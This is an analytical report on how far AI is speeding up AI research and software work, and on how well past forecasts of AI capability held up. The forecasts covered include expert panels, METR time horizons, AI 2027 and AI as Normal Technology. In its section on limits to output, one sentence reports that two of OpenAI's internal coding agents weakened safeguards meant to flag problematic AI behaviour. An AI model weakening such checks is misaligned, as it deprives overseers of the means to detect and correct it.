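Self-reported time savings tend to be too high. People are more likely to remember the afternoon when an agent did a week's work than the hours they spent correcting it. They also count work they would never have done by hand. Someone who gets an agent to build a chart tool may report 20 hours saved, although without AI they would have skipped the tool. METR (2025) considered the finding that people are bad at estimating their own speed-up much more robust than the finding that AI slowed them down. In its 2026 review of an Anthropic risk report, METR also criticised an earlier staff survey for its sample size, framing and coarse questions.

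Developers in the 2025 trial thought their tasks took 0.80 times as long with AI when the tasks actually took 1.19 times as long, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. Dividing Anthropic's figures by 1.5 as a crude correction gives a slight slowdown in autumn 2025 and a speed-up of about 2.7 times by April 2026. The 1.5 comes from other people using older tools, so 2.7 is only a rough guess. But a constant bias can't explain the rise. If Anthropic's staff had not become any faster, their overestimate would have had to more than triple in seven months.

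### Inside the AI companies

AI companies have the shortest wait for access to the technology, because they want it, can afford it and need nobody's permission to use it. By April 2026 every department at OpenAI, including legal and finance, did most of its AI work through the company's coding agent, Codex, according to the news site NeuronFeed. OpenAI reports that 95 percent of active users inside the company use plug-ins, which connect an agent to a company's data and tools, in a given week, compared with 21 percent at the customers that use AI most and 9 percent at typical customers. They can all buy the same product, so most of the gap comes from slow adoption.

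OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, estimated how often agents finish research tasks without human help. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the success rate rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent for tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed what they gave the agents, so better models may not explain the whole rise.

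The median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October at list prices, 62 percent more than in September. Over 250 working days that would be $600,000, though OpenAI pays less than list price for its own models. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* reports similarly rapid growth. Use has grown much faster than the success rate, so growth in use is a poor measure of how much more research gets done.

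METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 to find out whether AI was speeding up the company's research. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the central estimate as 1.9 times, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's report omits most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it.

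METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the extra speed. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, noted that the estimate falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models. Anthropic had said in an August report that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, wrote that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version of that report.

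Google DeepMind reported in October that its own progress had not sped up significantly, even though AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, 2026). Google attributed Gemini 4 Argon's unusually strong results to more computing power and organisational investment.

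Google's leaders have sounded more excited. Sergey Brin, whose forecast for self-driving cars proved too optimistic, said in October that AI development at Google was speeding up and that researchers and models were building the next version together (凤凰网, *布林谈Gemini 4*, 2026, in Chinese). In November DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in DeepMind's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). Faisal (2026) pointed out in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* that Kavukcuoglu did not claim the process runs on its own.

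Google released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November, but a company can release models more often without improving them any faster. The October report deserves more weight than an interview about new products because it used a measured index, at least until Google publishes the index again.

### Rewriting 800,000 lines

In 2026 GitHub rewrote the software that runs its Copilot coding agent in Rust, a programming language, producing more than 800,000 lines of code. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (2026), in the newsletter Engineer's Codex, reported that this took about three and a half months and that one engineer, backed by a team, drove most of the work. The engineer put the AI bill at about $120,000, or 15 cents a line, and estimated that the job would once have taken a whole team a year or two. If we assume a team of six at $250,000 a person each year, that would have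 cost $1.5 million to $3 million. The estimate of the time saved comes from someone whose employer sells AI coding tools.

An even faster rewrite shows how much such work depends on tests. Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) describes how one engineer, supervising Claude, converted about 535,000 lines of the Bun project from another language in 11 days. Reading almost 49,000 lines a day at one line a second would take over 13 hours, so the engineer must have relied on tests for most of the checking. Sumner has a stake in this account, since Anthropic, which makes Claude, bought Bun in 2025.

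Rewriting an existing program is close to the best case for AI, because the old program shows what the new one has to do, and developers can run both and compare the results. A team building something new has no existing program to work from or test against.

### Jobs, hiring and pay

Developers' jobs have not collapsed, but beginners have had a hard time. In the first version of their payroll study, published in August 2025, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen nearly 20 percent from its peak in late 2022, while employment of older developers had held steady or grown. The job site Indeed counted 36 percent fewer tech vacancies in July 2025 than in early 2020. The Bureau of Labor Statistics put developers' median pay at $133,080 in May 2024, 0.6 percent more than a year earlier, while consumer prices rose about 3 percent.

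AI can explain only part of this. Vacancies began to fall in spring 2022, months before ChatGPT, as rising interest rates ended a hiring boom. When firms stop hiring, beginners suffer most, with or without AI. These figures also predate the agents of 2026, so we can infer little from them about what happens once an agent can finish half a day's work. The 2026 version of the study found a similar gap for young workers across all the most exposed occupations.

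The effect on jobs depends heavily on which speed-up estimate is right. By the same arithmetic as for radiologists' scans, a speed-up of 1.22 times leaves the number of developers unchanged if people want 22 percent more software. A speed-up of 4 times across the whole job would require people to want four times as much. The rewrites are an example of cheaper software creating demand, since GitHub might not have paid a whole team for two years to redo a program that already worked.

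### What still limits output

Where everyone adopts AI quickly, output depends on how reliable the agents are, how much checking they need and how quickly people can decide what to build. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at only 25 percent of those that involved writing code to run and serve models. That difference affects how much time the agents save. Suppose a task takes a person three hours, checking an agent's attempt takes half an hour, and the person does the task themselves if the agent fails.

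| Agent's success rate | Average time with the agent | Time saved |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2.75 hours | 8% |
| 46% | 2.12 hours | 29% |
| 79% | 1.13 hours | 62% |

At a 25 percent success rate, an agent that takes 45 minutes to check saves nothing at all.

Companies still have to check AI's work. In October OpenAI reported that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour. Google still requires a person to review code changes before anyone submits them. Better tests can replace some of this checking, as they did for Bun, but somebody has to know what to test for.

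Even perfectly reliable code would leave the rest of the job. Suppose coding takes a share c of a developer's time, and every finished feature also needs a fixed amount of other work, such as talking to users. If AI makes the coding s times faster, total output grows by a factor of

1/((1 − c) + c/s)

If coding is half the job, making it 4 times faster raises output only 1.6 times, and even infinitely fast coding would at most double it. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, used a similar argument to estimate how much AI helps Anthropic's researchers, though some colleagues disagreed with the assumptions. One commenter on Kwa's post said they could now test product ideas faster but found good ones about as often as before.

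Two other rough estimates are close to 1.6. If Anthropic is improving its models 1.9 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80 percent of the extra speed, AI alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast. In OpenAI's survey, the median researcher would rather lose 40 percent of their team's headcount than lose coding agents. If output is proportional to headcount, six people with agents then produce at least as much as ten without them, a ratio of at least about 1.7. The agreement between these figures is weak evidence, because the survey question was hypothetical and progress on benchmarks is not the same as output.

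The formula probably underestimates the effect of making code easier to produce, because people can replace some of the other work with code. For example, instead of arguing over three designs for a week, a team can build all three and see which one users prefer. Lorica also noted that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop Anthropic's progress from speeding up further over the next year.

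Coming up with new ideas is harder to automate. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, tested whether recent models could invent a training method as good as a newly published human one they had never seen. The models used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time on experiments, but their best attempts achieved only 15 percent of the human method's improvement.

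## Forecasts of what AI would be able to do

The best-known early forecast of AI capability was far too optimistic. In 1965 the economist Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. He did not expect mass unemployment, because he thought people would keep the work where machines had the smallest advantage. In 2026, 41 years after his deadline, there is still plenty of work that no machine can do.

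Since 2020 most forecasters have made the opposite mistake.

### The tournament of 2022

In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected forecasts from 169 people about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Some were experts in one of these fields, and the others were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments. They answered 172 questions, 38 of which had resolved by mid-2025. The table, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, shows four results on tests of AI and the probability each group had given to them.

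| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU (multiple-choice exams in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The olympiad, a yearly contest for secondary-school students, was the biggest surprise. The median expert had expected an AI to win gold in 2030, and the median superforecaster in 2035.

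The experts did better than the superforecasters. The rapid improvement of large language models drove all four results, so they are closer to one surprise, which the experts thought about 2.5 times as likely as the superforecasters did. Multiplying the four ratios between the columns gives a factor of 65 instead, but that treats the results as independent, like coin tosses.

The experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate over all 38 questions, because the experts did better on AI but worse on climate technology. Both groups expected too much of climate technology. The median expert forecast that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster said $4.50. It cost $7.50. The experts also forecast that machines would capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the superforecasters forecast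 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. The experts expected more change in both fields, so their better record on AI is weak evidence of better judgment.

Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat two rules that require no knowledge of the subject, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it did not beat the rule that extends the trend.

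### The expert panel

Since June 2025 the same institute has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a monthly survey of more than 300 computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions.

In 2025 the median expert gave a 60 percent chance that by 2040 AI would substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous questions in mathematics that each carry a million-dollar prize. The most optimistic quarter of experts gave at least 81 percent, and the most pessimistic quarter 30 percent or less. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis settled the question in November 2026. Given the median forecast, the early date was more surprising than the event itself. If the chance had been the same every year, 60 percent by 2040 would imply about 6 percent a year and roughly 9 percent by the end of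 2026. Most of the experts probably expected the chance to grow as models improved, which would make their figure for 2026 even lower.

The panel also underestimated AI's progress in coding. LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) is a set of difficult programming problems. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best model to solve 14 percent of them in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

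A reader of that article pointed out that the score came from only 15 problems, so 33 percent means five problems and 14 percent means about two. Four earlier models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. A model that solves a fifth of such problems on average will, by luck, solve at least five out of 15 about one time in six. The forecast was clearly too low, but a single result on 15 problems isn't enough evidence that models made five years of progress in a few weeks.

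### METR's time horizon

Forecasters now argue most about METR's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. METR pays skilled professionals to do its tasks, which are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. For some tasks it relies on an expert's estimate instead. It then runs each model six times on every task and fits a curve, which we can write as

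p(T) = 1/(1 + (T/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time T, h is the 50 percent horizon (the task length at which p is one half), and β sets how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. Setting p to 0.8 gives the 80 percent horizon, h × (1/4)^(1/β), which is a quarter of h when β is 1.

METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can do a day of anyone's job. The professionals come to each task as a new employee would, so someone who knew the project would often need less time. The tasks also have clear instructions and answers that a program can check, and most jobs don't consist of such tasks. Horizons vary by field, too. In a January note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) put them 40 to 100 times lower for work that requires seeing and operating a computer screen. Claude Sonnet 4.5's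 horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes.

In spring 2026 the expert panel predicted the longest 80 percent horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that on 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

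Growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in a little over eight months means doubling every seven months, the average pace from 2019 to 2025. Horizons had more recently doubled about every four months, and at that pace would have passed six hours by December. The median expert also expected an eight-hour horizon only in 2030, and the median superforecaster in 2028. Even if horizons doubled only every seven months, models would reach eight hours in autumn 2027. The experts had therefore assumed that progress would slow sharply, when it was speeding up.

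Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, made a similar mistake and then overcorrected. In mid-January 2026, when the record 50 percent horizon was about five hours, Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40 hours. Five weeks later METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. In March, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra 2026) raised the forecast to over 100 hours.

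*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's results on a new task set that includes much longer tasks. By late November, models such as GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that length was doubling every 3.6 months, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). A work week of forty hours is at the top of the range that Cotra thought likely in January, and less than half of the March forecast.

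The work-week figure is rough. METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 long tasks when it revised its task set in January, and most of the times in the newest set are estimates too. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the older data and found that a plausible error in the human times could shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A 40-hour horizon could then be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, so the trend is much more reliable than the horizon lengths themselves.

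The same proportional increase in an AI's time horizon is harder to achieve at some task lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the results of 26 models on 228 tasks and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Recent doublings reflect larger gains in ability than some of the early ones did.

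### Judgment and everyday work

Kinniment and colleagues also tested models on work that no program can grade. They asked models to design new tests of AI for METR's own use, and METR's staff found none of the tests useful. The staff rated Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this task, whereas a year earlier every model had been clearly below it. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR has too few tasks of this kind to estimate a doubling time.

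The gap is even larger for the tasks that AI companies' own staff give to agents. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) used data that OpenAI and Google had published about internal use to estimate 80 percent horizons of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine at Google. Estimates for the same models on METR's scale were 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. Naam argued that the gap was also growing, because the horizon at OpenAI had risen far more slowly since June than METR's trend implies.

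OpenAI's published success rates show where the growth occurred. The horizons below come from fitting the kind of curve METR uses to OpenAI's two rates for each month, with each rate placed at the middle of its range of task lengths.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |
| β | 1.0 | 0.66 |
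| 50 percent horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 80 percent horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

Two data points are weak evidence of a trend, and staff may have changed what they asked agents to do. Still, the October result matches Naam's 16 minutes. The 50 percent horizon doubled about every five months, not much slower than on METR's tasks, while the 80 percent horizon hardly changed. Agents got much better at long tasks but not much more reliable on short ones.

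Better models may not fix all of that. Suppose one task in four fails for reasons unrelated to its length, such as a missing password or a request that nobody could fulfil. Then even a perfect agent succeeds only 75 percent of the time, and its 80 percent horizon is zero. An employer would still care about those failures, since somebody has to deal with them. Benchmarks exclude such tasks by design, so forecasts based on them overstate how much everyday work AI can do, even when the predicted trend is right.

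### The AI Digest survey

At the start of 2025, 421 people answered a survey by AI Digest, a website about AI progress, on what would happen by the end of the year. They were enthusiasts rather than a representative sample of experts. Nearly three quarters reported professional or academic experience in AI, mostly five years or less. Half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Epoch AI, a research organisation, compared their median forecasts with what happened.

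| Measure | When they answered | Median forecast | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research (1 = human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing real software problems | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
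| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts were good. Two were almost exact, one was too high and two were too low. Forecasters who expected human-level machines by 2030 did no better than those who expected them later, so the survey is no reason to trust either group more about the long run.

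Part of the success came from lucky timing. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and the best FrontierMath score jumped from 2 percent to about 24. Forecasts made before the announcement were about 30 percent too low on that benchmark, and those made afterwards were about 10 percent too high.

The forecasts were furthest off on revenue. Respondents expected it to reach $16 billion a year, and it reached nearly twice that. This was partly because the organisers' starting figure was out of date. It used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, and by December the three companies were already earning about $6.4 billion a year. But many respondents also assumed that revenue would double or triple each year, and even tripling the correct figure gives only $19.2 billion. Revenue actually grew 4.8-fold. Only 58 percent of respondents' 80 percent confidence ranges contained the true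 figure, the worst result in the survey.

People who were more optimistic than almost anyone about what AI would be able to do still underestimated demand for it, since revenue measures how much customers pay for AI rather than its capability. They also overestimated public worry about technology roughly threefold. Few of them had seriously underestimated the models, so they must have misjudged how customers and voters would respond.

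### Grading AI 2027

*AI 2027*, which the non-profit AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is the best-known forecast of very fast progress. In the scenario, AI learns to do all the coding at a leading company early in 2027. This speeds up AI research so much that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, follows within the year. The scenario gives enough dates and numbers for readers to check it against events.

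In February 2026, the AI Futures Project graded its own AI 2027 scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. For each prediction, it estimated how fast progress had been relative to the scenario, where 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast. The overall figure was about 0.65, a pace at which an event that the scenario placed a year after publication would take about 18 months. The SWE-bench score was far behind, at 74.5 percent in mid-2025 against a predicted 85 percent. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead, at about $20 billion against a predicted $18 billion.

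In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead put the pace at 70 to 90 percent in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Progress may have sped up, but they had also changed which predictions they graded, dropping the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, which had gone badly, and the computing-power predictions for late 2025. They also acknowledged wrong predictions, including the scenario's prediction that the Chinese government would have merged the country's AI projects by then.

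By November the same group thought that AI progress had moved ahead of the scenario. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI was already speeding up AI research as much as the scenario had predicted for five months later. The calculation relies on METR's heavily redacted assessment of Anthropic, which is very uncertain.

Time horizons, by contrast, are behind the scenario. In February the group calculated that keeping pace with it would require an 80 percent horizon of about three work weeks by the end of 2026. The best figure METR had reported by late November was about one work week. That figure is probably for success half the time, and an 80 percent horizon is always shorter than a 50 percent one. The gap is therefore at least a factor of three, which would take nearly six months to close at the current doubling time.

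Two measures of one scenario can thus differ by almost a year, and people who grade their own forecast have to choose between them. In February, averaging over categories gave a pace of about 0.65, while averaging over individual predictions would have given 0.75 and taking the median would have given 0.84. The group chose the lowest figure, which was the least favorable to its forecast.

The annual State of AI Report also grades its own predictions, and its score depends heavily on how partial hits are counted. It has graded 69 predictions since 2018 as 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses, which is 48 percent if only full hits count. For 2025 it recorded two hits, five partial hits and three misses, which is 20 percent if only full hits count and 45 percent if partial hits get half credit.

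### Who was wrong, and by how much

Percentages from different benchmarks are hard to compare, but errors in time are easier. The table shows how early or late each forecast was.

| Forecast | What happened | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Herbert Simon, 1965: machines can do any human work by 1985 | Not true in 2026 | More than 40 years too fast |
| Superforecasters, 2022: olympiad gold in 2035 | 2025 | 10 years too slow |
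| Domain experts, 2022: olympiad gold in 2030 | 2025 | 5 years too slow |
| Expert panel, 2025: 33% on hard coding problems by the end of 2030 | Reached soon after the survey | Up to 5 years too slow |
| Expert panel, 2026: 80 percent horizon of 3.4 hours by December | 3.1 hours in May | About 7 months too slow |
| *AI 2027*, graded in 2026 | 65 to 90% of the predicted pace | 1 to 6 months too fast per year |

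Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored a wider set of forecasts against 18 months of progress and found the same order. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggested that something the leaders promised within six months would take six to 18 months. This rule is loose and gives a wide range of dates for longer forecasts. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted that AI would be better than almost all humans at almost all things by 2026 or 2027. If that took three times as long, the later date would move to 2033.

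Extending the recent trend would have given the best forecast in most of these cases. Experts who underestimated progress had often thought a task looked hard or expected the pace to slow. *AI 2027* overestimated progress because it assumed the trend would speed up. METR's data suggest that this has now begun to happen, though less than the scenario required.

The forecasts that proved too slow all involved problems with checkable answers, so they are weak evidence that forecasters have underestimated AI at work that depends on judgment. One question in the 2022 tournament covers more of that work. It was whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance and domain experts 9 percent.

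## The forecast that AI would spread like earlier technologies

Forecasters who underestimated AI after 2020 were mostly trying to predict its test scores. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think test scores are a poor guide to when AI will change the economy. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, which Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, makes the fullest case that AI will spread the way electricity and computers did. They expect this "normal" technology to transform the economy, but over decades.

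### Why they expect it to take decades

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that benchmarks measure progress in AI methods rather than the usefulness of products, and that the work easiest to score is rarely the work that matters most. A program can check whether a model has sorted legal requests by area of law, because each request has a correct answer. Good lawyers may disagree about how to draft a court filing, so no program can score the draft, though automating this work would change the profession far more. Forecasting questions often have the same flaw. On the forecasting website Metaculus, a question about "human-machine intelligence parity" depended on exam questions in mathematics, physics and computer science, and forecasters gave a 95 percent chance of parity by 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor thought that reaching parity by this definition would not even help predict whether AI will replace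 professionals.

A capable system can also be unreliable. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, could learn chess in a few hours by playing against itself because losing a practice game does no harm. Self-driving cars also improve through practice, but they do it on real roads, where safety limits how much each round of practice can exceed the one before. Their development took more than two decades. An AI agent that books travel can do less harm than a car, but a company still can't let it learn by getting thousands of customers' bookings wrong. And because much of what an organisation's employees know isn't written down, AI may have to learn complex work separately in each organisation.

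In 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor reported tests of models that three leading companies had released over about 24 months. Accuracy rose sharply, but reliability rose by only 5 to 10 percentage points, according to *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026), the text of a keynote that Narayanan gave at a machine-learning conference in July. The tests covered whether an agent gets the same task right every time, whether it still works after small changes in its surroundings, whether it can tell that it has failed, and whether anyone can undo the damage from a failure.

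Ordinary benchmarks don't measure the first of these. Suppose two agents both score 70 percent. The first gets the same seven tasks out of ten right every time, so a firm can give it those seven and keep the other three. The second fails at random 30 percent of the time on every task. Its chance of getting a given task right ten days in a row is 0.7¹⁰, or under 3 percent, so the firm has to check everything it does.

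Where mistakes can do serious harm, organisations wait even longer to adopt new methods. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier helped to list about 50 uses of software that predicts what individuals will do, such as who will commit another crime. Most still ran on decades-old statistical methods. Their example of how newer methods can fail is a tool from the health-records company Epic for spotting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in Epic's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so its test results partly reflected the doctors' own judgments.

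Lastly, organisations take a long time to change, as factories did with electric motors. The essay treats product development and adoption as a loop, in which companies improve a product by watching people use it, and people use it more as it improves. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on the essay, notes that on this view each round of AI progress has to wait until the previous one is in wide use. It also gives the counterargument that an AI might pick up general skills while becoming superhuman at coding, and then advance in other fields without much feedback from users.

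### Clarifications in 2025 and 2026

Since the essay appeared, Narayanan and Kapoor have mostly explained what would and would not be evidence against it. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they reported that the *AI 2027* forecasters kept asking them what the world would look like in 2027, and that they answered "pretty much like the world in 2025". They declined to describe 2035 or 2045, because they think the choices of people and governments will decide that. They also warned that if their view is wrong, it is more likely to be completely wrong than slightly wrong.

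The guide also argues that AI adoption is slower than it feels. In the 1990s, people started using the internet gradually, as prices fell and websites multiplied. A new AI feature reaches everyone on the day of its release, so people constantly have to decide whether to use it, and they usually decide not to. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, but a year later it apparently had only 200 million.

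In the keynote, Narayanan added that the framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as AI that designs its own successors. Even then, he does not expect a laboratory milestone to suddenly put everyone out of work, because the obstacles are outside the laboratory. He said the last stage of diffusion, in which firms reorganise, had not really begun even in software, where he estimated that coding was perhaps a third of the work.

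Narayanan also said that even if AI capabilities froze, today's models could transform the economy over a couple of decades. He expects a great deal of change eventually. *AI Links, 7/18/2026* (Kling, 2026) quotes an interview in which he said AI would do any task that people can specify precisely, leaving humans the work that nobody has yet defined.

### The predictions so far

The essay's predictions have no dates, and the essay gives no probabilities, so nobody can compute a Brier score for it. But Narayanan and Kapoor meant some of the predictions to show whether AI was behaving like a normal technology. The table quotes those predictions.

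| Prediction | Late 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "slow diffusion will continue to be the norm in high-consequence tasks" | Medicare pays only for scans that a doctor has read, and Waymo has about 4,000 cars | Right so far |
| "AI will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at "forecasting geopolitical events (say elections)" | The best AI forecasters are level with professionals | Right so far, narrowly |
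| The same for "persuading people to act against their own self-interest" | Most experiments ask for much smaller sacrifices | Open |
| AI will "blow past human performance" in "relatively few real-world cognitive tasks" | AI has proved theorems that had defeated mathematicians for decades | Weaker than in 2025 |
| "an increasing percentage of human jobs and tasks will be related to AI control" | Developers spend more time checking agents, but AI assists only about 5 percent of US work hours | Right in software, too early elsewhere |
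| "this transformation will be primarily driven by market forces" | Malpractice insurers exclude AI, but so do Medicare's payment rules | Mixed |
| "a gradual increase in the role of automation in AI development" | The success rate of OpenAI's research agents doubled in seven months, with no single leap | Right so far |

Early scoring favours a forecast of slow change, because twenty months after publication the world would look much the same whether the change was going to take ten years or forty. The Census Bureau's figures are a better test because they measure the speed of adoption. The share of American firms using AI has been growing at a logistic rate (k) of about 0.5, which would take it from 10 to 90 percent in about nine years. That is faster than "decades", but the figures cover only adoption, not the reorganisation Narayanan has in mind.

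The persuasion prediction is hard to test because it is about getting people to act "against their own self-interest". Narayanan and Kapoor criticised a study in which the largest sacrifice was something like giving a £20 bonus to charity, which people often do without any persuasion. An AI that can talk people into a small donation may be unable to talk them into emptying their savings accounts, and researchers can't ethically test the latter.

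Mathematics is the most awkward case for this forecast. In the July keynote, Narayanan said that language models seemed "nowhere close" to great feats of human creativity, with perhaps a few exceptions in narrow areas. By the end of October, OpenAI's models had proved the local smoothing conjecture, which implies two other central conjectures in its field. He could reply that computers can check proofs, and that he has always said AI is best at checkable work, but it is now much harder to call the exceptions narrow.

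The guide's claim that the AI community was "nowhere close" to recursive self-improvement has held up less well than the essay's prediction of gradual automation. METR estimates that Anthropic's pace had nearly doubled by October 2026 and that AI was responsible for most of the increase. Automation is not slow, but it is still gradual in the sense the essay meant, because people still choose the research questions.

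### AI against professional forecasters

The prediction about forecasting is the most precise, and Metaculus has tested it six times since 2024. In each season a team of ten professional forecasters and a team made up of the best bots answer the same questions. In Metaculus's spring 2026 tournament there were 99 of these, on subjects from elections to how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter. The professionals' forecasts stayed hidden so that the bots could not copy them. For a yes-or-no question each team's forecast is the median of its members' forecasts, and the bots' score is

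100 × ln(p_bots / p_professionals)

where each p is the probability a team gave to what actually happened. Zero means the teams did equally well. A score of −20 means the bots gave the actual outcome about 18 percent less probability than the professionals did.

| Season | Bots' average score | Clear win for the professionals? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | No |
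| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

When Narayanan and Kapoor published the essay, the bots were far behind and seemed to be falling further back. A year later the gap had almost closed. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the summer difference was too small, relative to the variation between questions, to be evidence that either team is better. The professionals still do better as individuals. Nine of the ten beat every bot in spring, and four did in summer.

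AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to the public and to bots, in September 2026. No AI had won before, AFP reported in October. A year earlier, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*, a simple bot built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had come 37th. The Cup ranks entrants by total points, which favours those who answer every question and update often. Bots can do that with little effort, while most people have jobs that limit their time for forecasting.

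A different benchmark, ForecastBench, gave a similar result in July. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically level with superforecasters. However, the institute had last collected superforecasters' forecasts in 2024 and had to estimate how they would do on newer questions. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) identified another weakness. On questions taken from prediction markets, ForecastBench gives entrants the current market price, and by 11 August none of its 527 forecasters had clearly beaten that price. Copying the price would therefore have done about as well as the best human or AI forecaster.

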